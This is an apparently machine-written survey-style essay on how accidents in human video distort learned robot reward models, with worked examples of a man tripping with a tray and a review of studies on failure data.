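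The paper *generalized inverse reinforcement* points out that Shiarlis and colleagues assume someone has already labelled each demonstration as a success or a failure. Video of people does not come with such labels. An accident detector could in principle supply them, but using one this way would be risky. If the man trips and the tray slides safely onto the table, the detector could correctly report an accident. A learner that treated this report as a failure label would then treat dishes on the table as an outcome to avoid.

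The method also needs some successful attempts to learn what the goal is. From failures alone, a robot would learn only to avoid breaking dishes, which it could do without carrying the tray out of the kitchen.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The confident answer in the stool example depends on the probabilities we assumed. Suppose a different observer believes that people rarely misjudge the height of a stool (0.02 instead of 0.3) but often fetch one for the middle shelf (0.3 instead of 0.02). For this observer, the same trip to the stool lowers the probability that the woman wants the flour from 0.30 to about 0.03. The two observers saw the same behaviour but disagree about what she wants because they have different beliefs about how people make mistakes.

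Could they settle this by watching her for longer, and preferring the simplest explanation of everything she does? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that they could not. Their argument splits the explanation of any behaviour into two parts: a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. Behaviour reveals only the combination. A change in one part can always make up for a change in the other, as the tray clip shows:

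| What the man wants | How he turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Dishes on the table | Competently, apart from the occasional trip |
| Broken dishes | Flawlessly |
| Dishes kept whole | By always doing the opposite of what would achieve his goal |
| Nothing | By following fixed habits, whatever their effects |

Each row predicts exactly what the camera recorded. Footage of the man sighing and sweeping up the pieces would not help tell the rows apart, because someone who wanted to break the dishes and then look sorry would do the same.

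Armstrong and Mindermann found that the first explanation is probably not the simplest by a formal measure, even though it seems so intuitively. They measure an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Any explanation has to reproduce all of the man's behaviour. Once a program does that, it needs only a short extra instruction to specify that he wanted to do exactly what he did, or that he wanted nothing. The sensible explanation must also specify which parts of his behaviour came from his goals and which came from his clumsiness, habits and limited attention. Those details make the program longer, so a preference for short programs tends to favour the absurd explanations.

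People often work out what others want, and most viewers of the tray clip would agree at once on what the person wanted. But they rely on assumptions that are not in the footage, such as that people don't want to break their dishes and that rugs sometimes trip them. A program that learns goals from video needs similar assumptions, and more video of the same kind will not supply them.

### What an accident label adds

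Labelling the fall as unintentional adds one such assumption, that the man's behaviour after 5.1 seconds did not come from his goal. This rules out the second row of the table, in which he breaks the dishes on purpose, but does not identify which of the remaining possibilities was his goal.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 0.90 probability that the man is taking the dishes to the table, a 0.09 probability that he is taking them past the table to a sink, and a 0.01 probability that he plans to smash them. Suppose his walk looks the same in each case, and that the dishes would break with a probability of 0.01 if he was going to the table or the sink, and 0.95 if he wanted to smash them.

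| Goal | Before the fall | After the fall, no label | After the fall, with a correct accident label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 90% | 46% | 91% |
| Sink | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Smash the dishes | 1% | 49% | 0% |

Without the label, the broken dishes make an unlikely goal look as probable as not. The label rules out that goal, but the table stays ten times as likely as the sink in every column because the label doesn't show where he was heading. Evidence of that has to come from the footage before the onset, the setting, or someone who already knows.

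The label is also less independent than it looks, because the Oops! annotators had only the footage and presumably judged a fall accidental partly by guessing what the person was trying to do, using the same everyday assumptions. A detector trained on their labels passes those assumptions on to a learner, which is useful because the learner cannot get them from behaviour alone. It also passes on the annotators' mistakes, such as labelling a stuntman's deliberate fall an accident.

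Accepted risks are harder to deal with, because even a correct label can mislead. A skateboarder who lands a difficult trick once in every ten attempts does not mean to fall, so "unintentional" is the right label for the other nine. Yet he knows that he will probably fall and tries anyway. The learner will infer that he should stay at home if it treats falling as something he would do anything to prevent, but if it discards the falls as accidents, it will infer that they have no downside for him.

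His decision to try does say something about this trade-off. Let V be how much he values landing the trick and C how much he minds a fall, both compared with not trying. If he weighs the odds sensibly, trying is worthwhile only when

0.1 × V > 0.9 × C

so landing the trick must matter to him more than nine times as much as a fall. But this assumes that he knows his odds. If he wrongly believes that he lands half his attempts, then V only has to be larger than C. The accident label cannot settle which is true, since he falls in the same way in both cases. The same question arises in the kitchen, where someone who overloads a tray to save a second trip has accepted a small risk of breaking everything.

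Lucky successes, such as the golfer's ball that bounces off a tree and onto the green, can mislead a learner in two ways. If it discards everything after the onset of the accident, it loses the one frame that shows the goal directly. If it treats the outcome of every accident as unwanted, it infers the opposite of the goal. To avoid both errors, the learner would need to judge whether the person was glad of the outcome, as well as whether the action was unintentional. A later action may show this, as when the golfer leaves the ball where it is and takes out his putter.

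## How do accidents get into a learned reward, and what could a detector change?

A system that learns a reward from video needs a rule that gives each frame a target score. Most of these rules assume that the person in the video succeeds. Chakravarthy and colleagues point out that the goals of intentional actions are easy to infer because the outcome defines them. When an accident determines the outcome, the same rules produce wrong targets, and a detector can correct only some of them.

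Suppose the tray clip lasts 10 seconds. The man trips on the rug at 6 seconds, and the dishes lie broken on the floor from 7 seconds on. If he hadn't tripped, he would have set the tray down at 8 seconds, so his true progress when he trips is 6/8, or 0.75. The results for this clip follow from the rules by arithmetic, and nobody appears to have measured such results on real accident videos.

### Scoring progress by elapsed time

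Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a reward model on robot demonstrations that they assume to be successful. In simplified notation, their main loss is

loss = sum over frames of (V(o_t) − t/T)²

where V(o_t) is the model's score for the frame at time t and T is the length of the clip. The loss is smallest when the score equals the share of the clip that has passed. The tray clip therefore teaches a score of 0.6 for the moment before the trip and 1.0 for the broken dishes. It also undervalues the walk (0.6 instead of 0.75), because T includes the time the man spends on the floor.

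In ReWiND, the robot's reward at each step is the model's score. If the model gives broken dishes the top score wherever they lie, a robot that immediately drops the tray gets that score within about a second, while one that carries it to the table takes eight. ReWiND also adds a bonus when a human supervisor confirms success, which the robot would not get for broken dishes. Whether the bonus outweighs the extra reward from dropping the tray early depends on its size.

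The time rule is still in use, for example in *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026), and researchers have applied it to videos of people. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how much time separates two frames. They write "We assume the demonstrations are optimal", but their training data is Something-Something V2, in which some workers were asked to spill water or fail to attach things. Because the training ignores the class labels, a pour that misses the glass counts as an optimal demonstration. Using the labels would help. Concept2Robot, described in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (2021), takes its rewards from a video classifier, which can learn spilling as a separate class.

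### Treating the last frame as the goal

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, introduced VIP, which learns from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activity. VIP picks a stretch of video, treats its last frame as the goal, and learns an embedding in which the distance between a frame and the goal reflects how many steps remain. A robot moving from one frame to the next then earns

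reward = (distance to the goal before the step) − (distance to the goal after it)

If both endpoints of a stretch are chosen at random, 64% of the stretches from the tray clip end after the trip, and most of those have broken dishes as their goal.

The user supplies a goal image for each robot task, so this does not by itself give a robot the wrong goal. The danger is greater when the goal comes from the video. *LIV* (2023), a related method, pairs the last frame of each video with a written annotation that describes the outcome. If a video ended in an accident and its annotation described what the person was attempting, training would link the description of the task to an image of the accident.

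Even with a correct goal image, the accident can distort the distances. Leaving out VIP's discounting of distant steps, the tray clip teaches that the man at 6 seconds is 1 second from broken dishes, and successful clips teach that he is 2 seconds from a laid table. In any embedding, the direct distance between two points cannot exceed the length of a detour:

distance(broken dishes, laid table) ≤ 1 + 2 = 3 seconds

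Whole dishes on the counter are 8 seconds from the table, so the broken ones would score as closer to the goal. This happens because the distance is the same in both directions, even though nobody can undo the breakage. Alakuijala and colleagues make this point about dropped objects, and their time regression avoids the problem by taking the two frames in order. A trained embedding only approximates these distances, so the effect could be weaker in practice.

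VIP has nonetheless worked on a real robot. With about 20 demonstrations per task, policies trained with its rewards succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials on four tasks. Policies that used the same visual features but only copied the demonstrations succeeded in 10% to 50%. Any accidents in Ego4D evidently do not keep the method from working, but Ma and colleagues did not test how performance changes with the number of accidents.

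### Using final frames as examples of success

A success detector is usually a classifier trained on images of success and failure. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) has a person label the images and sets the robot's reward to the logarithm of the probability of success. *PAKT* (2026) instead gives a reward of 1 when that probability exceeds 0.85. Accidents can enter such systems only through labelling mistakes. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, the operator pressed a button when the task was complete.

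The risk arises if, to save this work, an engineer takes the final frame of every human video as an example of success. For images that look alike, a well-fitted classifier outputs the share that carry the success label:

probability of success = successes / (successes + failures)

If the failure examples come only from the first half of each clip, broken dishes appear only among the success examples. The classifier will then give broken dishes a success probability close to 1, even if accidents are rare.

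The classifier's scores depend heavily on the choice of failure examples. *Learning Multimodal Contact-Rich Skills from Demonstrations Without Reward Engineering* (2021) takes many of these examples from the demonstration videos, because a robot can otherwise find situations that fool the classifier. If the tray clip supplied its frames at 7, 8 and 9 seconds as failures and its last frame as a success, broken dishes would score only 1/4, well below PAKT's threshold. But the same choice would lower the score of a laid table in any successful clip that runs for a few seconds after the dishes are down.

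*SERL* (2024) describes another defence, called VICE, which adds every situation the robot reaches to the failure examples. Suppose that 2 of 100 clips end in broken dishes and the other 98 in a laid table. If the robot then breaks dishes 18 times, the score for broken dishes falls to 2/20, or 0.1, without any accident detector. But the robot has to break many dishes first, and its real successes also count as failures. After 98 successes, the score for a laid table would fall to 98/196, or 0.5.

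### Four ways to use a detector

If a detector finds the trip, we can discard the clip, cut it where the trip begins, give less weight to frames that are probably unintended, or use the later frames as negative examples. The table applies each option to the time rule, using invented weights and assuming that the detector marks the trip at exactly 6 seconds.

| Use of the detector | Target just before the trip | Target for the broken dishes |
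|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Discard the clip | – | – |
| Cut at the onset, keep the original timing | 0.60 | – |
| Cut at the onset and rescale | 1.00 | – |
| Weight the frames | 0.60, with weight 0.9 | 1.00, with weight 0.1 |
| Use later frames as negatives | 0.60 | 0 |

Discarding the clip removes the wrong target without supplying a correct one. If the robot drops a tray, the model still has to score the broken dishes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained only on successes may reward failures highly. Removing every accident from the training videos would therefore not guarantee that accidents score low.

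Cutting the clip keeps six seconds of good footage, but software usually then makes the mistake of treating the shortened clip as complete. It divides the elapsed time by 6 seconds instead of 10, so the frame with the man in the middle of the kitchen, tray in his hands, gets a target of 1.0. A robot could then earn full reward by stopping there. *Event2Reward* (2026) avoids this by giving time-based targets only to successful segments, measured up to an accepted moment of completion, which the cut clip lacks. Keeping the original timing is less harmful but arbitrary, since the target just before the trip would drop from 0.6 to 0.3 if the recording had run for 20 seconds. The right divisor is 8 seconds, which has to come from successful clips of the same task.

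The other two rules also need care after the cut. The last frame now shows a man carrying a tray, so it should not serve as a goal or an example of success. VIP can still learn from the walk if the user supplies the goal image, because the time between any two moments of the walk is correct.

Weighting looks like a safe compromise, but it may change nothing. For the broken dishes, the loss becomes

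0.1 × (V − 1.0)²

which is still smallest when V is 1.0. A low weight has an effect only when something else pulls the score in another direction. If the training data also included one fully weighted example of broken dishes with a target of 0, the best score would be 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Weighting also relies on the detector's probabilities, which may be poorly calibrated. A related idea is already in use for a different problem. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) trains on human video through a separate objective that takes reliability into account, because hand movements reconstructed from video are often inaccurate.

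Of the four options, only using the later frames as negatives teaches the model to score the breakage low. *Robometer* (2026) shows the desired pattern in robot failures, with predicted progress rising at first and dropping sharply after a spill or a dropped object. A target of 0 is still too high, because intact dishes on the counter also have a target of 0. A target below 0 would give a robot that broke everything a lower score than one that had not started and could still complete the task.

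Negatives are also the riskiest option for lucky successes, because they give the lowest score to the outcome the person wanted.

### What a one-second error does

Even the better detectors miss the onset by more than a second in about a quarter of fail clips, and whether they place it too early or too late matters more than how far off they are.

If the detector marks the trip at 7 seconds, the shortened clip ends with broken dishes. Rescaling the targets to the shortened clip gives the broken dishes a target of 1.0, the same as without a detector. With the original timing they get 0.7, which is still higher than the 0.6 for the moment before the trip, so the model learns that falling is progress. If the frames after the mark were used as negatives, the model would learn that broken dishes are bad, but it would still learn to reward the fall from the frames just before the mark.

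If the detector places the accident at 5 seconds, cutting with the original timing loses only one second of walking. Rescaling is still wrong because it assigns a progress of 1.0 to a man whose true progress is 0.625. Negatives become more harmful because a second of competent carrying now has a target of 0. Excluding a second on either side of the mark from both the good footage and the negatives would guard against both errors.

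### When accidents average out

Squared-error training pulls the score for similar-looking frames towards the average of their targets. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hand that passes the same point twice, once on its way to open a drawer and once after putting something inside. The two moments are 4 steps and 1 step from the end, so a model given single frames learns about 2.5 for both.

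In the tray example, successful and failed clips both contain the walk, so their targets mix. Only the failed ones contain broken dishes:

| Share of clips with this accident | Score for the man at 6 seconds | Score for the broken dishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.747 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.720 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 1.00 |

So ordinary successes correct the score for the walk but not for the breakage. The rarity of accidents still helps in other ways, because a real network may not exactly fit two odd clips among a hundred, and a robot that never breaks a dish will never receive the false reward. But robots that learn by trial and error often drop things, especially at first.

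When a method combines several final frames into one goal, varied accidents distort the goal less than similar ones. If 2% of the clips end in broken dishes and the rest in a laid table, the average embedding of the final frames lies 2% of the way from the laid table to the broken dishes, and at 40% it lies 40% of the way. Accidents that end differently (a tray caught in a door, soup on a wall) shift the average in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out instead of adding up.

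Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) assume in *UR-VC* that each time-based target is true progress plus an error specific to that episode. Averaging over independent episodes reduces the error, but averaging neighbouring frames of one episode does not, because those frames share the same error. Their method finds similar frames in other episodes and averages the targets. For the man at 6 seconds, successful clips could raise the target from 0.6 towards 0.75. The broken dishes would keep their target of 1.0 if no other episode had a similar frame. Even with matches, that target could not fall below 0.7, because the paper's settings limit each correction to 0.3.

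Zhao and colleagues designed this for slips within episodes of a robot folding cloth. The robot succeeded in 142 of 180 trials with their corrected labels and 131 of 180 without progress labels. The difference could be due to chance, and the comparison does not show whether corrected labels work better than uncorrected ones.

The overall share of accidents can also be misleading, so the share within each task is more useful. Suppose a collection has 100 tasks with 100 clips each, and 200 of the 10,000 clips show accidents. If every task has two accidents, ordinary successes dominate in every task. But if 90 of the accidents come from one difficult skateboard trick, a learner that copies outcomes will mostly learn to fall off the skateboard when attempting that trick, even though the overall share is still 2%.

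### What filtering can remove

Developers already filter human video, which can improve training. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), adding raw Ego4D clips to a robot's training data gave worse results than robot data alone. Clips with visible hands and stable, reliable motion estimates gave better results in the later stages of training. *EgoForesight* (2026) also checks image quality, visible hands and overall motion, and *RynnVLA-001* (2025) checks for hands and rejects videos that show faces, since these are usually not first-person. These checks select usable footage but don't test whether the person meant what happened. The motion check may remove some falls by chance, but the improvement is not evidence that filtering out accidents helps.

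Discarding episodes that contain accidents also discards recoveries. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released 3,156 robot episodes, of which 263 contain a mistake, and all of them end in success. A filter that rejected every episode with a mistake would remove 8% of the collection, although the mistakes take up only 1.3% of the frames. It would also remove 73% of the episodes in which an operator stepped in to correct the robot, which contain much of the evidence about how to recover. Zhao and colleagues included 1,795 demonstrations of recovery in their training data to provide such evidence.

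Wang and colleagues keep the mistakes but lower the target during each one. The target falls at the rate at which it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero, and then climbs fast enough to reach its end-of-stage value on time. If the man stumbles from 6 to 7 seconds but still serves dinner at 10, his target rises to 0.6, falls to 0.5 during the stumble, and then climbs by about 0.17 a second to 1.0. The rule suits a stumble better than a smashed tray, for which a drop of 0.1 in a second is far too small. It also needs labels for both the start and the end of the error, while most detectors of unintentional action give only the start. Wang and colleagues tested how well models predict these targets, but did not test whether robots learn better from them.

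Filtering can also leave few examples of a rare skill. If a skateboarder lands a trick in 10 of 100 clips, a perfect filter would keep only those 10. A filter with the 2020 network's false-alarm rate of 27.6% would wrongly discard about 3 of them.

The third loss is examples of what to avoid. Some methods make substitutes by reversing successful videos. ReWiND plays part of a demonstration backwards with decreasing targets, so that a robot picking up a cup appears to drop it. TimeRewarder also trains on pairs of frames in reverse order, and without these pairs it mistook failed grasps for partial success. But a successful tray clip played backwards shows a man walking backwards with whole dishes, never broken ones, so the accident clip contains information that the substitutes lack. Reversal also adds to the harm if the accident clip is left in the training data, because playing it backwards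 would teach the model that turning broken dishes into whole ones is a step away from the goal.

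## Do reward models that separate failure from success work better?

Researchers could test whether accident labels improve a learned reward by training the same reward model on four versions of one collection of human video. The first would keep the accidents unlabelled, the second would label them as failures, and the third would remove them. The fourth would remove an equal number of ordinary clips instead, to show whether any difference came from the accidents or from having less data. Robots would then practise with each reward model, or each model would rank the same attempts.

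No one appears to have published a test of this. Most of the evidence about failure data comes from robot studies, where people can judge failures against a known instruction. In those studies, failure examples usually help a reward model rank failures below successes. Researchers have rarely checked whether this improves the policy, the trained program that controls the robot.

### Rewards learned from human video

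*Track-and-Complete* (2026) comes close to the direct test because it starts from a single video of a person failing. A humanoid robot imitates the usable part of the motion. A multimodal language model infers what the person intended and generates a reward for completing the task, which guides the robot after the usable motion ends. For the tray clip, the robot would copy the walk up to the trip and then earn reward for getting the dishes to the table. But the video is already known to show a failure, and the reward comes from the inferred goal, so the method does not show how a reward model would be affected by a few accidents in a training set of thousands of clips.

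Rewards from unsorted human video can also be useful. Alakuijala and colleagues treated every training clip as a success, although some showed staged failures, and their reward still helped a simulated arm learn several tasks faster than it did with a reward given only for completing the task. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) predicts how points on the relevant objects should move and rewards the robot for matching that motion. It reports that a robot's success rate on a task rose by over 30% after an hour of practice. These comparisons are with other rewards or with the robot's starting policy, so they don't show how much better the same rewards would be without accidents in the training video.

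### Unfinished actions in place of failures

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) trained a success detector on everyday human video by fine-tuning Flamingo, an early multimodal language model, to answer questions such as "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?"

The clips came from Ego4D, whose annotators had narrated each action and marked when an object began to change state. Du and colleagues treated that moment as the point of success. For a negative example, they took frames from the same eight-second clip before the change began. They used Flamingo to turn the narration into the question.

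The negative examples therefore show actions that have not happened yet. A person reaching for the ice cream is a negative example, although nothing has gone wrong so far. This method could also label an accident as a success. If someone knocked a glass off a counter and the narration was "the person drops the glass", the question would become "Did the person successfully drop the glass?" and the answer would be yes.

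The table compares the results with those from a simulated house and from a robot arm that inserted and removed gears. In those two settings, people had labelled real successes and failures. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes with the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. Ranges cover the six gear tasks.

| Test | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Detector built for that setting |
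|---|---|---|
| Simulated house, new episodes | 83.4 | 80.6 |
| Simulated house, new tasks | 59.3 | 49.9 |
| Robot arm, usual camera | 82.1–96.0 | 97.3–99.1 |
| Robot arm, new camera angle | 75.9–91.0 | 50.9–85.8 |
| Ego4D, new videos | 62 | – |

Flamingo reached 99% on the Ego4D training clips, so it had learned those clips but little that applied to new ones. Human video may not be the main reason for its low score on new clips, because it scored just as low on new tasks in the simulated house, and Ego4D covers far more tasks than the robot's six. The robot scores for the usual camera are also inflated, because that test set included all the training episodes.

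Du and colleagues used the robot detector to select successful demonstrations and trained policies to copy them. These policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, with 20 trials per task. In a harder test on one task, the success rate was 30% when Flamingo selected the demonstrations and 33% when the purpose-built detector did. The researchers did not compare these policies with one trained on every demonstration, so the experiment does not show how much the filtering helped.

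Flamingo is several generations old, and later reward models mostly use robot data. Some still use human clips. For example, *Adapt2Reward* (2024) combines human videos of various tasks with failure videos that it sorts into clusters, but the failures come from robots.

### Screening clips by the order of their frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which estimates progress without any training on failures. GVL prompts a multimodal language model with a written task and a video's shuffled frames, and the model estimates how far along the task each frame is. Shuffling matters because a model that receives the frames in order can simply answer with rising numbers. The model also receives the true first frame as a reference point, since many videos look plausible whether played forward or backward.

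To screen clips, one can put the estimates back in order and calculate how closely they rise with time. A clip in which progress rises steadily gets a correlation of 1. The estimates below are invented, for clips with frames two seconds apart and the task "carry the dishes to the table":

| Clip | Estimated progress at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds | Rank correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| He delivers the dishes | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | 1.0 |
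| He trips and the dishes break | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.4 |
| He walks slowly and stops halfway | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 | 1.0 |

A threshold of 0.8 would reject the accident but keep the unfinished attempt, because the correlation measures only the order of the estimates. A lucky success would also pass, which is correct when the aim is to learn the goal. The result also depends on how the task is described. With the caption "man drops dishes", the broken dishes could get the highest estimate, and the accident would then pass.

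Screening works only if good clips reliably get high correlations. *Robometer* tested GVL with GPT-5 mini on successful videos from robots and scenes outside its training data, and the average correlation was 0.21. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore have rejected most of the good clips as well. Robometer's own progress estimates had an average correlation of 0.94 on the same videos.

*Robometer* also tested how screening training data affects the resulting policy. Its model searched unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot doing various things and picked the 100 segments that best matched an instruction. Averaged over two tasks, policies trained on these segments succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best competing selection. The paper attributes the other policies' low success to segments that showed the right task done badly. This supports removing failures from training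 data, but these policies copied the robot's actions directly. A learner that only extracts a reward from the same segments might be less sensitive to bad ones.

### Manufactured failures

Large collections of robot video consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so researchers often create examples of failure from them. ReWiND, for example, reverses the videos. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses two other methods. The first changes the instruction but keeps the video, so a robot that puts a pepper in a pot becomes an example of failing to "clean the pot on the stove". The second cuts the video short without changing the instruction.

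Their reward model scores video of a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). It was trained on these manufactured failures, successful demonstrations and RoboArena, a set of robot trials in which evaluators typed an instruction, watched the result and scored it. Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller of their two models without some of the manufactured failures. The table gives the average error in points on the five-point scale, so lower is better.

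| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on manufactured failures cut the error on the whole benchmark by 42% but made no difference on RoboArena, where the failures really happened. Most of the rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations, along with failures that the same method manufactured, although people checked every label. Without such failures in training, every demonstration from those sources has a score of 5, so the model is likely to give a 5 to anything that looks like a demonstration.

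Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from one type of robot are too narrow and that manufactured ones add needed variety. That may be right, but their test cannot confirm that the variety helps with real failures on other robots. All three training sets also included RoboArena's real failures, so the results don't show how well manufactured failures would work alone.

*Robometer* provides stronger evidence that rewound videos help. It tested the model on successful, flawed and failed attempts by robots at three universities, none of which were in the training data. It measured how well the model ranked attempts at the same task using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The full model scored 0.643. Leaving out the rewound videos lowered the score to 0.480, a larger drop than leaving out comparisons with real failures and flawed attempts (0.585)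 or with videos of other tasks (0.560).

So backwards videos helped a model rank attempts that weren't played backwards. The test attempts may still be tidier than ordinary robot failures, because the researchers deliberately collected attempts of varying quality.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, are more critical of manufactured failures. They argue that an altered success cannot faithfully show how a robot fails when its errors compound. They tested ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5 and a fine-tuned model called Dopamine on RoboArena trials. All three ranked 72% to 77% of pairs the same way human evaluators did on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% on tasks involving tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one example, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some, but the rewards from ReWiND and GVL kept rising.

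These results are weak evidence against rewinding itself. ReWiND uses a small network, and *Robometer* found that an enlarged version of that network still ranked attempts almost at random (0.01) after training on Robometer's data, including its real failures. The large pretrained model that Robometer normally uses scored 0.64, so the choice of network could explain much of ReWiND's poor performance. Tian and colleagues also score an attempt by adding up its rewards, which can favour a slow attempt over a quick success if the recordings differ in length.

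Relabelling or shortening a video of a success, like reversing it, cannot add events that were never filmed, such as dishes breaking during a delivery.

### Real failures

Real failures are harder to use than altered successes because it is often unclear how far a failed attempt got. *Robometer* avoids the problem by comparing attempts. Its model receives two videos and one instruction and learns, with a cross-entropy loss, to choose the video that shows the instruction carried out better. If one video shows a waiter delivering dishes and the other shows the man falling, nobody has to decide whether the man's progress was 0.75 or 0 when the dishes broke. The model learns to estimate progress from successful attempts only, and learns from the comparisons to rank failures lower.

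To measure what each part contributes, the researchers trained one version on progress alone, one that added comparisons made from successful videos, and one that also added failed attempts. They trained each version twice, once on their full training data and once on only simulated data from the LIBERO benchmark. In the table, "gap" is the average difference between the final rewards for success and failure.

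| Training | Real robots: ranking | Real robots: gap | Simulation: ranking | Simulation: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Also comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Also failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If there are no ties, the rise from 0.54 to 0.64 means the model orders about 82% of pairs correctly, up from 77%. On real robots, comparisons without failed attempts account for more of the improvement than the failed attempts do.

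The simulated result probably overstates the benefit. The researchers made both the training and test failures by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations, so the model had already seen this kind of failure, although the test tasks were new. In the other ablation, leaving out the comparisons with failed attempts reduced the simulated ranking score only from 0.919 to 0.890. Failed attempts may have stayed in that training set in other kinds of pairs, which would explain why the drop was so much smaller.

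The researchers then used the three simulated versions to train policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave. Policies trained with the reward model that had been trained on failures needed less practice than those trained with either of the others. This is the only experiment among these studies that measures how failure data affects a trained policy. The researchers chose these two simulated tasks because a simple success reward eventually reaches nearly 100% on both, so the experiment shows that failure data can speed up learning, but not that it leads to a better final policy.

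The finished reward models also worked on real robots. With Robometer's rewards, a policy's success rate at taking a bowl from a dish rack rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it reached 70%, while RoboReward's policy stayed at 20%. RoboReward did worse partly because it often gave full marks for moving the wrong object. Lee and colleagues had earlier used RoboReward to raise success on two tasks from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80%. Rewards from a person raised success to 75% and 90%.

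Each of these percentages comes from 20 trials. The two models also differ in their training data, their loss and how often they give a reward, so we cannot attribute Robometer's lead to its failure data. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But a gain in accuracy may not help if it is limited to manufactured failures, because the model might give a robot the same rewards as before for the mistakes it really makes.

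Tian and colleagues tested a way to use real failures without retraining GVL's underlying model, by adding examples to its prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding robot videos of those failures raised ranking accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but did not help on tool use. Accuracy on tool use and pouring rose by about 10% only when each video also came with a reward for every moment.

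GVL generated those rewards. For each pair of attempts, it produced ten sets of scores, and the researchers kept one that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. They then used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. This suggests that footage of a failure is most useful when the model also learns when the reward should drop. An accident detector could identify that moment, at least roughly.

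However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, and Tian and colleagues did not compare them with an equal number of extra success videos, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the tasks at all. They also measured only the rankings and did not train a robot with the improved rewards.

### Are failure examples necessary?

A reward model can also learn what success looks like and detect failure as a departure from it. *Dream2Reward* (2026) trains on successful demonstrations and lowers the reward when the robot's motion no longer matches the successful continuation it predicts. In 400 real robot attempts, it scored a random success above a random failure about 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer, which had trained on failures. The two-point difference is too small to rank the models, but Dream2Reward's result shows that failure examples are not always needed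 to separate failure from success.

Many of the failed attempts in that test looked nearly complete before the robot dropped something or stalled. Rewards based on progress often stayed high after the failure, while Dream2Reward's reward fell.

This approach depends heavily on its examples being actual successes. If they included falls, the model would learn to expect falls. Accident detection could therefore be useful even if failure examples turned out to be unnecessary, because it could filter accidents out of the success examples.

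Tian and colleagues discuss a related objection, that collecting failures is unnecessary because multimodal language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web. They reply that general footage is a poor substitute for robot behaviour that people have judged. Their prompting results fit this reply, but they also weaken the case for human accident videos, because GPT-5 should have needed less help if fail clips from the web were enough to teach a reward model about failure.

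Another objection is that reward models lack information such as force and touch, rather than failure data. Tian and colleagues point out that people judge the same attempts correctly without feeling those forces. A reward model might also need fewer examples of failure if it could be made to give low scores when unsure, but they answer that it is very hard to estimate how often a model wrongly rewards failure when all its data show success.

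### From robots to people

Robot failures are labeled against a stated task. A RoboArena evaluator knows that the robot should pour nuts onto the plate because they wrote the instruction. An accident clip comes with no instruction, and a detector that marks when the man trips does not identify what he was trying to do. To compare his fall with a waiter's delivery, the way *Robometer* compares robot attempts, someone would first have to work out that both were taking dishes to a table.

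This is possible when people have written down the goals. Xu and colleagues' pairs of fail clips and successful videos, for example, would suit a comparison loss. A ranking can also still be correct when the annotator is wrong about the goal. If an annotator thought the man was heading for the sink, the fall would still rank below a video of someone putting dishes in the sink. Lucky successes would be a problem, however, because ranking one below an ordinary delivery would teach the model to prefer one good outcome over another.

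Training data for reward models can label an accident in human video as the better of two clips. *Robometer* includes 37,030 clips from Epic-Kitchens, a collection of first-person kitchen videos, which make up about 3.5% of its data. It uses them only for comparisons because their captions and end times are unreliable. The collection has no failure labels, so the comparisons come from rewinding a clip or pairing it with another task. In a rewound pair, the forward version always counts as better, even if it shows an accident. Kitchen accidents are probably too rare for this to matter much, and *Robometer* reports that training on these clips alone helped the model score robot videos.

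Some kinds of failure should carry over from robots to people better than others. Half the failures in Robometer's failure-detection test were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and broken dishes look much the same whether a person or a robot dropped them. The other half were attempts that stalled or stopped early, which are common for robots but rare among people doing housework. People also stumble and catch themselves in ways that a robot arm fixed to a table cannot. *Learning from Failure* (2026) instead uses human video to help a robot build corrections for its own failures, so the method does not need accidents in the human footage.

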